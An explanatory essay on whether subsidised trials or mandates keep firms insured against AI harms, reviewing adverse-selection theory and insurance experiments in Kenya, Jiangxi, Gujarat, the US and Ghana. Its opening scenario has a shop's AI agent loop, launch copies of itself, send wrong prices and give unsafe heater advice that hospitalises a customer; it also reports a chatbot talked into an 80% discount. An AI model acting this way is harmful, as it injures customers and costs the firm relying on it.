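# Subsidised Trials and Mandates in Insurance Against AI Harms: Who Stays Insured When the Subsidy Ends

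## The two policies and the problem of who buys insurance

Insurance against AI harm covers losses caused by an AI system's mistakes or misuse. A government that wants more firms to hold this insurance can pay part of the premium for a while, hoping that firms keep the cover once they have tried it, or it can require the cover by law. Governments have used both methods for decades in crop, flood, health and motor insurance, and economists have a fairly well-developed account of why either might be needed. It starts from the fact that what a policy costs the insurer depends on who buys it. When a subsidy ends and the price rises, some buyers leave, and what the insurer must charge next depends on the risks of those who remain.

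### What the cover would pay for

A hypothetical shop with twelve staff sells gas heaters online. It is a deployer, a company that uses an AI model in a product or in its own work; the company that built the model is the developer. The shop's AI agent answers customers' questions and sends them quotes. One weekend the agent gets stuck in a loop, launches copies of itself, and sends 300 customers prices that are far too low. It also tells one customer that a heater is safe in a room with no ventilation, and that customer ends up in hospital.

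Some of the resulting costs fall directly on the shop: the usage charges the looping agent ran up, the technician who finds and isolates it, and the work of writing to 300 people. First-party cover pays the policyholder for losses like these. If the customer in hospital sues, liability cover pays for the defence and for what the shop legally owes. In November 2026, the US insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small firms that combines the two. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes the insurer's own claim scenarios, which include a quoting agent in a very similar loop.

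Other policies are narrower. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, offers small firms a liability policy that covers claims of bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. According to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, it pays defence, settlement and judgment costs. The hospital claim seems like one the policy could cover, but the usage bill does not. A customer who only lost money because the shop withdrew a quote has suffered neither an injury nor property damage, so the policy may well not cover that claim.

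It is not certain that the shop would owe anything on the quotes. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a case from a February 2026 social media post. A customer of a small UK business reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that a firm which presents a chatbot as its official service channel should generally honour what the chatbot promises, though the hour of haggling weakens this customer's claim. A Canadian small-claims ruling partly supports this view. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered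 to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the award for negligent misrepresentation was C$650.88. That amount is small, but 300 wrong quotes could lead to many such claims.

The shop can't easily make the developer pay. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid it over the previous twelve months. The shop also can't be sure whether its existing policies cover AI harms. They may provide silent cover, which exists only because a policy does not mention the risk, or contain an exclusion, a clause that removes the risk from the cover. The law firm Fenwick notes that US insurers have had a standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. If the shop is judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay the damages a court could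 order, much of the benefit of liability cover goes to the injured customer, so the shop has less reason to buy it.

### Subsidised trials, mandates and what to count

In a subsidised trial, a public body or another sponsor pays part or all of the premium for a set period, after which the buyer must pay the full price. A mandate is a legal duty to hold the insurance. The state may enforce it strictly, weakly or not at all, and if nobody checks compliance, the mandate can leave the market largely unchanged.

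People who ask whether such a policy "worked" tend to combine three questions. The first is about uptake, the share of eligible firms that hold cover at a given time. The second is about retention, the share of firms covered during the trial that still hold cover after the subsidy ends. The third is whether the firms that stay are riskier or safer than the ones that left. A trial can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the shop with the heaters stays and ten carpet shops leave, retention is poor, but the insurer still covers the business most likely to put someone in hospital.

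Retention is the easiest of these figures to collect, since the insurer already has it, but it is a poor measure of what the subsidy achieved. Suppose a sponsor offers subsidised cover to 1,000 firms, all of them accept, and 400 still hold cover two years after the subsidy stops. Retention is 40%. If 400 of every 1,000 similar firms that never had the offer also buy cover at the same price, the subsidy has had no lasting effect on the number of insured firms. If instead only 200 firms stay insured and 20 of every 1,000 similar firms buy cover without the offer, retention is 20%, but the trial has added 180 insured firms.

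The key figure is the persistent effect, which is later uptake among those once offered a subsidy minus later uptake among those never offered one, when both face the same price. It is zero in the first case and 18 percentage points in the second. Measuring it requires a comparison group, ideally one the sponsor chose by lottery, because firms that volunteer for a trial probably already wanted insurance more than others did.

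One possible cause of a persistent effect is an experience effect, a change in later demand that comes from having held the insurance. The shop might see a claim paid or find the insurer's advice useful. It might also pay premiums for two years, claim nothing, and conclude the money was wasted. Price anchoring also works against retention, because a buyer used to paying $1,000 may balk at $4,000 even though $4,000 would have seemed reasonable at the start.

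### Why a higher price leaves riskier buyers

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked why people over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance when the price could rise to match their higher costs. Akerlof's answer was that a rising price changes who applies. Older people know more about their own health than an insurer can learn from a check-up, so as the premium rises, the healthier ones drop out and the average applicant gets sicker. The insurer then needs a still higher premium. In the worst case, no price covers insurers' costs and nobody sells a policy, even if every person would have paid their own expected cost. Akerlof took this as an argument for public medical cover.

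This is adverse selection, in which people with higher expected losses are more likely to buy or keep cover when its price does not reflect their risk. Akerlof's figures are consistent with adverse selection but do not prove it. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. Insurers refusing to sell to older people would have produced the same drop, and Akerlof suspected that insurers were wary of selling to them. Akerlof also quotes an insurance textbook on the potential for adverse selection wherever a policyholder is free "to persist or to discontinue". When a subsidy ends, every policyholder faces that choice at the same time and at a higher price.

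Buyers in Akerlof's model can only accept or refuse a policy. Real insurers also vary how much cover they sell, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) analyse this case in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. In a hypothetical market, half the firms have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss and half have a 5% chance, and insurers can't tell them apart. A single full-cover policy breaks even at $30,000. A rival offers $900,000 of cover for $27,500. A low-risk firm that switches saves $2,500 and gives up cover that would pay out $1,000 a year on average, so it switches unless it is very averse to risk. A high-risk firm would give up $5,000 of expected payouts for the same saving, so it keeps full cover. The rival collects $27,500 from each low-risk firm and pays out an average of $9,000. The original insurer is left with the high-risk firms and loses an average of $20,000 on each,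 so it can't keep selling full cover at $30,000.

So a shared policy never survives in their model. If the market settles, high-risk buyers get full cover at a price that matches their risk, and low-risk buyers get cheap partial cover, too limited to attract high-risk buyers. Low-risk buyers are worse off than they would be without the high-risk buyers, who gain nothing from this. When high-risk buyers are few, the market may not settle. After a subsidised trial, then, safer firms might move to a policy with a low limit instead of cancelling, and a count of policyholders would not show the change.

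The model is a stark one. Buyers in it differ only in their risk, and Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) object both to that restriction and to how often the model has no equilibrium. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, go back to a single fixed policy, which loses the point about thin cover but makes subsidies and mandates much easier to analyse. They draw three curves against the share of people who hold the policy:

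- The demand curve gives the most that each successive buyer would pay. For a buyer who dislikes risk, that is the expected loss plus something extra for peace of mind.
- The marginal cost curve gives the expected claims of the buyer who only just joins at a given price.
- The average cost curve gives the expected claims per head of everyone who has joined so far, and so the price at which the insurer breaks even.

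In insurance, unlike in most markets, the cost of supplying the product depends on who buys it. The people keenest to buy cover also cost the most to insure, so marginal cost falls as more people join, and average cost lies above it. It makes sense to insure anyone who values cover at more than their own marginal cost. But competition sets the price at average cost, which the safest buyers refuse to pay.

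### Five groups of firms

A small example shows how this happens when a subsidy ends. Five equal-sized groups of firms have expected yearly losses of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 per firm. Each firm knows which group it is in, but the insurer does not. Each firm values cover at its expected loss plus $8,000. The table lists the riskiest group first, because its firms will pay the most for cover. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars a year.

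| Group | Expected loss (marginal cost) | Most it will pay (demand) | Break-even price if this group and all riskier ones buy (average cost) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 58 | 50 | none |
| B | 40 | 48 | 45 | none |
| C | 30 | 38 | 40 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 28 | 35 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

**With no policy**, A and B buy at 45. An insurer could also break even by selling to A alone at 50, but a rival would offer 46, win both groups and make a profit. C will pay at most 38, and an insurer covering all three groups must charge at least 40. So three-fifths of the firms go without cover, although each values it at more than it would cost to provide.

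**A mandate** puts all five groups in one pool at a premium of 30. Counting one firm from each group, the cover is worth 40 more to the firms than the claims it will pay, compared with 16 in the voluntary market. The gain is very unevenly spread. A pays 28 less than the cover is worth to it, while D pays 2 more and E pays 12 more. Safe firms that complain about a mandate may therefore be right that it makes them worse off.

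The overall gain also depends on how much it costs insurers to sell and service a policy. If that costs more than 8 per firm, no firm's cover is worth what it costs, and the mandate makes the firms worse off as a group. Einav and Finkelstein make the general point that when insurance has running costs, data are needed to determine whether a mandate helps. Their calculations, like these, count only what cover is worth to the buyer, and so leave out the benefit to others, such as a customer in hospital who gets compensation.

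**A subsidised trial** takes 15 off the pooled price of 30. Firms pay 15, which is below even E's valuation of 18, so all five groups join. But the insurer has to quote 30 from the start. An insurer that began at 45 and repriced each year on the previous year's claims would settle at 35, where E would have to pay 20 after the subsidy and would stay out.

When the subsidy stops, the price returns to the full 30, and D and E leave at once. A, B and C remain, with average claims of 40, so the insurer loses 10 on every firm and raises the price to 40. C then leaves, the price rises to 45, and A and B stay. Einav and Finkelstein cite a real spiral like this in Harvard University's employee health plan. A sponsor who checked at the first renewal would report 60% retention, but a year later it would be 40%. The persistent effect is zero, because A and B would have bought insurance anyway.

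A and B, the firms that stay, have average expected losses of 45, compared with 30 for all firms in the trial, which pushes up the price of insurance. The effect on potential victims is less bad, because A and B are 40% of the firms but account for 60% of the expected losses.

If holding cover raises every firm's valuation by 5, C will pay up to 43, so three groups stay at a price of 40. D needs a rise of 7 and E a rise of 12, so all five stay only if valuations rise by 12, which takes E's from 18 to 30. If only A and B come to value cover more, the same groups buy as before, because A and B were already buying. This could easily happen in practice, since the riskiest firms make the most claims and so have the most chances to see an insurer pay. A sponsor could therefore collect many testimonials from grateful policyholders even if the subsidy had no persistent effect.

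The size of the trial also matters. Suppose valuations rise by the same 5 in a pilot too small to move the market price. Firms in C are then willing to pay 43, but the price is 45, so they leave. The pilot appears to have no effect, although the same trial across the whole market would have kept C insured at a price of 40. Price anchoring can also lower valuations. If the trial lowers every valuation by 4, B will pay only 44 and drops out, which leaves A alone at a price of 50 and the market smaller than it was before the subsidised trial.

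The same arithmetic applies to a weakly enforced mandate. A fine of 5 for going without cover keeps C but loses D and E, as does a permanent subsidy of 5 or a rise of 5 in valuations. Keeping everyone insured takes 12, whether from fines, subsidies or higher valuations. These differ in who bears the cost and how long they last. A subsidised trial is meant to raise valuations permanently by 12 a year through a temporary subsidy of 15 a year.

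### Observed risk, cautious buyers and careless ones

These results depend on the insurer being unable to tell the groups apart. If it could, it would charge each group its own expected loss, every firm would pay 8 less than the cover was worth to it, and all five groups would buy with no subsidy or mandate. Even an insurer that can only tell D and E from the rest can sell to both of them at 15 and to A and B at 45, leaving only C without cover.

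More information isn't always better, however. Einav and Finkelstein give an example with three types of buyer, all of whom buy at a common price of 6.2. One type, 60% of buyers, then becomes identifiable and gets its own price of 5. The costliest buyers now make up a larger share of the remaining pool, so its price rises to 8, and the safest type, who would pay at most 7.5, drop out.

By most accounts, insurers can see little of a firm's AI use. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, a body for insurers in the London market, which found that it is often unclear whether a client uses AI in the ordinary course of its business. Bacudo reports that Cowbell's underwriters do look at how a firm monitors its AI tools, what authority the tools have and which controls govern them. These are sensible questions, but Cowbell's policy is less than a month old, so there is no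 claims record to show whether the answers predict losses.

Even so, adverse selection requires the buyer to know more about the risk than the insurer does. CSIS assumes that firms do, since a firm knows which model it runs and whether a person checks the output, and infers that the riskiest deployers will be the most willing to pay. This inference rests on theory and seems stronger for some firms than for others. The heater shop knows that nobody reads the agent's messages before they go out, but it has little idea how often the underlying model gives dangerous advice. An insurer with claims from thousands of such shops might in time know that better than any of them.

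The opposite pattern, advantageous selection, can also occur. Those with lower expected losses buy or keep more cover, usually because people who worry enough to insure also take more care. Einav and Finkelstein cite evidence of this in US insurance for long-term care, where more cautious people were less likely to enter a nursing home and more likely to hold a policy. They also cite insurance that supplements public cover for older Americans, where cognitive ability may have driven the pattern. A shop that requires a person to approve every quote may also be more likely to buy AI cover. If so, the firms that stay insured after a trial are safer than average, and those that leave run the agents most likely to cause harm. That outcome is good for the insurer but worse for the firms' customers than the spiral in the example.

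Moral hazard makes it harder to find out which pattern holds. It means taking less care, or claiming more, because one is insured, as when the shop buys a policy and stops checking the quotes. If the firms that keep cover claim more than firms without it, they may have been riskier all along, or the cover may have made them careless. Einav and Finkelstein suggest separating the two by comparing buyers who hold the same policy but faced different prices. Since their cover is the same, it can't explain a difference in their claims. A subsidised trial that offers firms different discounts at random allows this comparison. If the firms that joined only at a deep discount claim less than those that joined at a shallow one, the selection is adverse, and the insurer can expect its average claim to rise when the discount ends.

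## Crop and flood insurance: what a payout does to later demand

A cheap first year could raise later demand through the experience effect or lower it through price anchoring. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers need to set first-year prices by lottery and later charge everyone the same price.

### Learning about a bed net

The cleanest test of this kind used bed nets rather than insurance. In *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, Dupas (2014) offered 1,120 households in western Kenya a voucher for a new insecticide-treated net, which was more comfortable than older nets and not on sale anywhere else. A lottery set each household's price, from nothing to $3.80, about two days' wages for casual farm work. When the net was free, 98% of households took it, compared with 7% at $3.80. A year later, in four of the six study areas, every household could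 buy another net for $2.30.

Among households whose first price was above $0.75, 14% bought a net the second time. Households whose first price was $0.75 or less were about 7 percentage points more likely to buy. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that a low first price raised later demand, but fairly good evidence that anchoring did not greatly reduce it. The difference probably also understates how much people came to like the net, because most of the high-subsidy households were deciding whether to buy a second one.

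Dupas then fitted a model to the purchases in both years. It assumes that a second net is worth 85% as much as the first, and allows for malaria risk falling where many neighbours have nets. In the model, a year's experience raises demand as much as a 30% price cut would, and the anchoring effect is close to zero. The estimated learning effect would be far smaller if a second net were worth as much as the first.

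Dupas acknowledges that two features of the design may have weakened anchoring. The vouchers showed the full retail price next to the discount, and neighbours held vouchers at different prices, so no single low price looked normal. A sponsor could also show the full price next to the discount at almost no cost. But even the $2.30 price was subsidised. The top first-year price of $3.80 included a 40% subsidy, so the full price was a little over $6, and nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to pay that.

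People also learn about a bed net much faster than about insurance. A household knows within days whether a net is comfortable and well made. At the two-month visit, 26% of owners gave protection from illness as a reason for preferring the new net, and after a year 40% did. An insurance policy has no comparable quality that a buyer can judge within days, and in most years the buyer pays a premium and receives no payout. Water disinfectant, which Dupas also discusses, seems closer to insurance. A bottle lasts about a month, which is long enough to notice that the water tastes of chlorine but too short to notice that the children have less diarrhoea. Dupas expects a one-time subsidy for disinfectant to do little for later demand.

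### Rice insurance in Jiangxi

Cai, de Janvry and Sadoulet (2020), in *Subsidy Policies and Insurance Demand*, ran a similar experiment with actual insurance among 3,474 households in 134 rice-growing villages in Jiangxi province, China. The People's Insurance Company of China had started selling rice insurance in 2009 at the government's request, and farmers in these villages had never dealt with the company before. The policy covered storms, floods, drought and extreme temperatures, and paid out when the average loss across a block of fields, usually belonging to 5 to 10 farmers, reached 30% of the crop. Payouts started at 60 RMB per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare) and rose to 200 RMB for a total loss, on land that normally brought in about 800 RMB per mu.

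The insurer set the full premium at 12 RMB per mu to cover expected payouts and its own costs. It deducted the farmer's share from a government farming subsidy already in the farmer's bank account, so farmers didn't need cash on hand.

In spring 2010, every household could buy the insurance for 3.6 RMB, after a 70% subsidy, and 41% agreed. Two days later, households in 62 randomly chosen villages learned that the insurance would be free for everyone, including those who had just turned it down. In the other 72 villages, the price stayed at 3.6 RMB. The researchers therefore know which households with free insurance would have paid for it, and can compare them with willing buyers who did pay. In 2011, a lottery gave each household one of eight prices, with subsidies from 40% to 90%. From 2012 to 2014, the price was 3.6 RMB for everyone.

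Second-year uptake was 56% in the villages that had received a free year of insurance and 50% in the others. After adjusting for second-year prices, Cai and colleagues estimated the difference at 6 percentage points, again significant only at the 10% level.

The comparison villages had also had a subsidy, only a smaller one, so this comparison doesn't quite measure the persistent effect a sponsor would want to know. No one faced the full price in either year. Each extra RMB lowered second-year uptake by about 5 points. If demand kept falling at that rate from 3.6 RMB to 12, uptake would drop by about 40 points, and few farmers would still be buying. Extrapolating this far beyond the tested prices is risky, but the results give little reason to expect that most farmers would have paid 12 RMB.

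### The effect of a payout

A windstorm hit several villages in the first year, and 59% of insured households received a payout. Among households that had paid for their cover, a payout raised the chance of buying again by 37 percentage points. It also made these households much less sensitive to price. Each extra RMB reduced uptake by about 8 points among buyers who had not received a payout, and by 1 to 2 points among those who had received one.

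A farmer who gets a payout has also just lost a large part of a crop, and the loss alone could make insurance look attractive. Cai and colleagues separated the effect of the payout from that of the loss by comparing farmers on either side of the 30% loss threshold. A block of fields with a 29% loss gets nothing and a block with a 31% loss gets at least 60 RMB per mu, although the damage is almost the same. The payout effect was still large in this comparison. Payouts did not change how much farmers trusted the insurer or how likely they thought another disaster was, so neither seems to explain the effect.

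To measure the effect of seeing other people receive payouts, the researchers had asked each household to name five close friends. Storm damage was patchy, so friends often had different losses. Uninsured households were 21 percentage points more likely to buy insurance the next year if more than half of their insured friends had received payouts. Households that had chosen to buy in the first year relied on their own experience, and their friends' payouts made no clear difference. The experiment itself may explain some of this, because at the second-year sales meetings the researchers told farmers who in the village had been insured and what the insurer had paid. A sponsor of a real trial could also publish payouts, but if it didn't, word might not spread as well.

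The test for price anchoring used households that had agreed to pay 3.6 RMB in the first year and faced a price of 3.6 RMB or less in the second. For households in the free villages, the price had risen from zero. For the others, it had stayed the same or fallen. If a free year had made 3.6 RMB seem expensive, the free group should have bought less. Instead, its take-up was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference well within the margin of error. That is reassuring about small price rises, but households might react differently to a jump from 0 to 12 RMB.

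Another drawback of free cover was that payouts did less to raise later uptake. Among willing buyers who got their cover free, a payout raised later uptake by 17 points, less than half the effect among those who had paid. Those with free cover also seem to have followed payouts less closely. In a short quiz about the previous year's payouts in the village, 59% of those who had paid for cover answered correctly, and the share was about 16 points lower among those with free cover. A full subsidy therefore gives more people the chance to see a payout but reduces the effect of each payout on later demand. In Jiangxi the wider reach outweighed the weaker effect, with 60% of households in the free villages eligible for a payout in the first year compared with 24% in the others.

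### A lesson that made payouts count for longer

In the first year, Cai and colleagues also invited about half the households in 86 randomly chosen villages to a lesson on insurance. It explained how insurance differs from a government handout and gave figures on past crop losses. Farmers then worked out what they would gain or lose by buying cover for five years in a row, depending on how many disasters struck. Many farmers had said they resented losing money in years without a disaster, and the exercises were meant to address that complaint.

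The table shows by how many percentage points a single payout in the first, second or third year raised uptake in the fourth year.

| When the household received its payout | Households invited to the lesson | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 42 | 5 |
| Second year | 43 | 51 |
| Third year | 47 | 63 |

Among households that had the lesson, a payout from three years earlier affected demand about as much as one from the year before. Among the others, a first-year payout had no detectable effect by the fourth year, and these households seem to have decided mostly on recent events. The estimates are imprecise (the 42 could plausibly be between 20 and 64), but the gap in the first row is too big to be due to chance.

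Cai and colleagues describe the change among households that had the lesson as permanent, but they observed an effect lasting three years, at a price that was still 70% subsidised. Part of what the farmers learned was also true only at that price. The policy's smallest payout, 60 RMB, covers five subsidised premiums of 3.6 RMB three times over, but only just covers five full premiums of 12 RMB. A farmer who had learned that insurance more than pays for itself would have good reason to reconsider when the subsidy ended.

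They advise governments to combine subsidies with education. The lesson cost only about 0.31 RMB per mu. Together with a 70% subsidy it cost 8.71 RMB per mu, and fourth-year uptake among these households was about 48%. A free year of insurance without the lesson cost 12 RMB per mu, and uptake was about 40%. They conclude that where farmers don't understand insurance well, a government that wants to keep uptake high would have to keep subsidising it and adjust the subsidy to recent disasters.

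*Subsidy Policies and Insurance Demand* (Cai, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2016), the working paper that preceded the published article, put more weight on this second option. It proposes a subsidy that varies by place and year, which the government can cut after a year with many payouts and must raise after a year with few. This may be an efficient use of a fixed budget, but the subsidy is no longer temporary. Other governments have stopped trying to persuade farmers to buy insurance, so farmers stay insured whether or not they remember the last payout. Mexico has provided free crop insurance to smallholders since 2003, and an Indian scheme requires farmers in certain areas who take bank loans for certain crops to buy cover.

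### How long people remember

Evidence from western India covers a longer period. From 2006 to 2013, the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a non-profit in Gujarat, sold rainfall insurance to farming households, eventually in 60 villages. *Dynamics of Demand for Index Insurance* (Cole, Stein and Tobacman, 2014) followed 989 of these households, which received randomly varied discounts and sales messages. The policies paid out according to readings at the local rainfall station, regardless of each farmer's actual losses.

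A payout in a village of 1,000 rupees per policy, about $20 or five days' wages, made households there 29 percentage points more likely to buy insurance the next year. Whether a household had itself received money made little difference that year. When Cole and colleagues looked back over three years, the effect of a village payout fell from 47 points after one year to 28 after two and 21 after three. Receiving the payout oneself added little after one year but about 25 points after two and three years. Cole and colleagues call this pattern curious and do not explain it.

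Payouts were typically much smaller than 1,000 rupees, averaging 182 rupees per policy when policies paid anything. By the 29-point estimate, a payout of that size would raise purchases by only about 5 points. Cole and colleagues also cite two studies with differing results. Earlier work by Stein in southern India found that households reacted strongly to their own payouts and little to those of others. In Ethiopia, Hill and Robles found that payouts slightly reduced later purchases.

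The US federal government sets the price of flood insurance, and a homeowner pays the same rate before and after a flood, so a rise in sales afterwards reflects a change in demand. Federal law requires cover on some mortgaged buildings, but enforcement is weak. Gallagher (2013) calculates in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* that 97% of homeowners with a policy bought it by choice.

Gallagher tracked the number of flood insurance policies per person in US communities hit by large floods between 1980 and 2007. It peaked at 9% above its pre-flood level in the year after the flood, then declined. In the more detailed data, which start in 1990, the difference was no longer detectable after nine years. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, a later analysis of places where flood cover is voluntary, found a 7% rise that was gone after five years and faded sooner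 in inland states.

Homeowners do not seem to have weighed the evidence carefully. Most communities had decades of flood records, so residents could learn little from one more flood. Demand rose as much after low-cost floods as after high-cost ones. It also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but got the same local television news as one that had, even where the two had quite different flood histories. Gallagher suggests that residents forget earlier floods, or that newcomers never learn about them. Demand fell back faster in growing communities, which supports the second explanation, but counties with high migration showed no clear difference from the rest.

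But Gallagher's figures capture the effect of floods, not just payouts. They include people who had no insurance and paid for their own repairs, or who watched a neighbour do so. In a subsidised trial that insures everyone, participants have no uninsured losses to learn from, only payouts.

### Years when nothing happens

The Jiangxi results depend on 2010, a year with unusually many payouts. That year, 59% of insured households received a payout, and the average was about 100 RMB per mu. If payouts are usually that size, a premium of 12 RMB can fund them for at most about one insured household in eight in an average year. Most buyers in most years would therefore experience paying for insurance and getting nothing back. Buyers of liability cover would see even fewer payouts because claims are rarer.

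A year without a disaster is little evidence of whether cover was worth having, since the buyer was protected against a loss that could have happened, but farmers still reacted to it. VoxDev's *Subsidy policies and insurance demand* (2020), a summary of the Jiangxi experiment, describes a strong discouragement effect among those who had paid and received nothing. The effect was weaker when cover was free. Among willing buyers who received no payout, those with free cover were 10 percentage points more likely to buy the next year than those who had paid. Among willing buyers who did receive a payout, those with free cover were 7 points less likely to buy. It is therefore hard to predict whether a free year would still have led to more later demand than a 70% subsidy if the weather had been normal.

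Cai and colleagues also tested whether being insured becomes a habit. Once they accounted for payouts, having held a policy in earlier years had no detectable effect on later demand. This gives sponsors less reason to expect that firms will renew out of habit.

The Gujarat data are a little more encouraging. Nobody received a payout in 2006 or 2007, yet 43% of the 2006 buyers bought again in 2007, and 35% of the 2007 buyers bought again in 2008. After 2011, when only one in seven buyers received a payout, 60% bought again. After 2012, when nearly three-quarters received one, 68% did. Payouts explain only part of the differences between years, because prices and policy terms also changed. Buyers in 2008, for example, paid twice as much per policy as buyers in 2007.

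The 43% is also weak evidence of what the first year achieved. Of the households that had turned the insurance down in 2006, 33% bought it in 2007. That is only 10 percentage points lower than the rate among the 2006 buyers, and some of the gap must reflect whatever had already made those buyers keener.

### Who stays after a payout

In Jiangxi, a payout depended on where a storm hit and on the average damage across several farms. Farmers who renewed because of a payout had been unlucky, and there is no particular reason to think they were worse risks than their neighbours. Renewals prompted by payouts would cause more trouble where the same people claim repeatedly. *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2021) reports that properties with severe repeated losses make up about 1% of US flood policies but 25–30% of claims.

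If owners like these renew because insurance has paid them, and people who have never claimed drop out, the experience effect produces adverse selection. An insurer could respond by charging more to those who have claimed, but the US flood programme did not do this in the years that Gallagher studied. This selection corresponds to the case in the five-group example where only the riskiest firms came to value cover more, and the subsidy added no insured firms in the long run.

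## Health insurance in Ghana and Nicaragua: enrolment after a one-off subsidy

People can use health insurance whenever they fall ill, so they should find out sooner than farmers with crop insurance whether it is worth the premium. Experiments in Ghana and Nicaragua tested whether people who joined a public health scheme during a temporary subsidy stayed in it afterwards. In Ghana, about half of those insured during the subsidised year were also insured three years after the trial began. In Nicaragua, fewer than one in ten were still paying after a year.

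### Vouchers in northern Ghana

Ghanaian law requires everyone to join a health insurance scheme, but nobody pays a penalty for staying out, and at the end of 2010 only 34% of the population were active members. *Selection and Behavioral Responses of Health Insurance Subsidies in the Long Run* (Asuming, Kim and Sim, 2023) reports an experiment in Wa West, a poor farming district with six health centres and no doctor. An adult there paid $8.13 for the first year (a $5.46 premium and a $2.67 registration fee) and $6.06 to renew on time. Children paid the fee but no premium. Average income in such areas was about $252 a year.

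The original experiment covered 4,406 people in 59 communities. There were three kinds of help, and a lottery decided whether each community got one, more than one or none. In subsidy communities, a second lottery gave each household a voucher for one-third, two-thirds or all of the cost of a year's cover. In information communities, fieldworkers visited on two days to explain the scheme's prices and benefits. In sign-up communities, an official visited on two days to enrol people, who otherwise had to travel to the district office, on average 20 km away.

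Asuming and colleagues measured the effect of the subsidy by comparing communities that received it with communities that got no help, 2,954 people in 44 communities in total. The first follow-up, at seven months, took place during the subsidised year, so it shows uptake during the trial. The second, at three years, took place well over a year after the subsidised cover had ended.

The table shows the percentage of people with cover. The last column adjusts for differences in age, household size, distance, earlier enrolment and the other kinds of help.

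| Offer | Before the trial | After seven months | After three years | Adjusted gap from the no-help group after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 27 | 23 | – |
| One-third or two-thirds subsidy | 24 | 71 | 44 | 16 points |
| Full subsidy | 17 | 77 | 50 | 21 points |

Across all subsidy levels, the persistent effect was 17 percentage points. With only 44 communities, this is a rough estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 34 points. The comparison also mixes two prices, because existing members could renew for $6.06 while newcomers paid $8.13. But anyone who let their cover lapse owed the premiums for the missed years if they came back.

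The results for the sign-up visits are another reason for caution. In communities that got only these visits, enrolment was no higher than in the no-help group after seven months, but 20 points higher after three years, compared with 15 points higher in communities that got only the subsidy. Asuming, Kim and Sim (2017), in *Long-Run Consequences of Health Insurance Promotion*, suggest that residents may have got to know the officials and later felt some pressure to join, but say they have no clear explanation. If a 20-point gap can appear without a clear explanation, chance may also have contributed to the 17-point gap. Asuming, Kim and Sim (2018), in *Selection and Treatment Effects of Health Insurance Subsidies in the Long Run*, concentrate on the subsidy, citing the inconsistent results and the small number of communities in each group.

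The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2017 version, the three-year effects of the one-third, two-thirds and full subsidies were 14.6, 8.1 and 12.6 points. In the 2023 version, they are 17.9, 14.3 and 20.4 points.

### Who stayed

Of the people who had cover at seven months and whose status was known at three years, 50% also had cover at three years. Some of this group had joined without a subsidy. The 2017 figures imply that retention was about 40% in communities with no help and about 15 points higher in communities with at least one kind of help. Even people who had paid the full price often left, so the 50% looks better by comparison.

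To work out whom the subsidy had brought in, Asuming and colleagues used the communities that got no help to estimate how many people would have joined anyway, and what they were like. After three years, 47% of people in the subsidy communities had cover. About 23% would have had it without the subsidy, so the subsidy accounted for the other 24%.

This last group was slightly less healthy than the people who stayed out. Before the trial, 10% of them had recently been too ill for their normal activities, compared with 7% of those who stayed out, although they reported no more sick days. Among people with cover at seven months, those who kept it had also been slightly sicker and had used slightly more care than those who dropped it. This is adverse selection, but the differences are small.

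Age and wealth differed more. The people the subsidy kept in the scheme were 19 years old on average, compared with 27 for those who stayed out, and they came from larger and better-off households. Their youth makes sense because renewing a child's cover cost only $0.60.

### Partial and full subsidies

There was no sign of price anchoring. Households that had paid nothing were at least as likely to have cover after three years as those that had paid part of the price. As with the Kenyan bed nets, the design may have weakened any anchoring, because the researchers presented the offer as a subsidy and told partly subsidised households how much they still had to pay. According to the 2017 account, the size of the subsidy also varied only for adults, because children's fees were always fully covered.

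Asuming and colleagues had expected members who paid part of the price to be sicker, because people who have to pay would be choosier about joining. They found no difference in earlier health or use of care between members with partial and full subsidies. One likely reason is that the two offers attracted mostly the same people. Uptake was about 64% with a one-third subsidy and 79% with a full one, so about four-fifths of those who joined for free would probably have joined at two-thirds of the price.

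These similarities are less certain than they look. In communities that got only the subsidy, the three-year effect was 10 points for partial subsidies and 35 points for full ones. People who stayed in the scheme because of a partial subsidy also seem to have been older, at 26 on average, than those who stayed because of a full one, at 15.

The most surprising result is that the offer of a partial subsidy increased later use of care, while the offer of a full subsidy did not. After three years, 5% of the no-help group had visited a health facility in the previous six months, and people offered a partial subsidy were 10.6 percentage points more likely to have done so.

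The explanation for this has changed. In *Long-run Consequences of Health Insurance Promotion When Mandates are Not Enforceable*, Asuming, Kim and Sim (2018) argued that partial subsidies had attracted sicker people. In a later draft, Asuming, Kim and Sim (2021) found no such difference in health before the trial. They proposed instead that people who pay for cover have more reason to learn what it offers and where to get good care, and use it more as they become familiar with it. By 2023 they called this speculation and said their data could not test it. In the abstract of the published article, Asuming, Kim and Sim (2024) still attribute the gap to how people behaved after joining.

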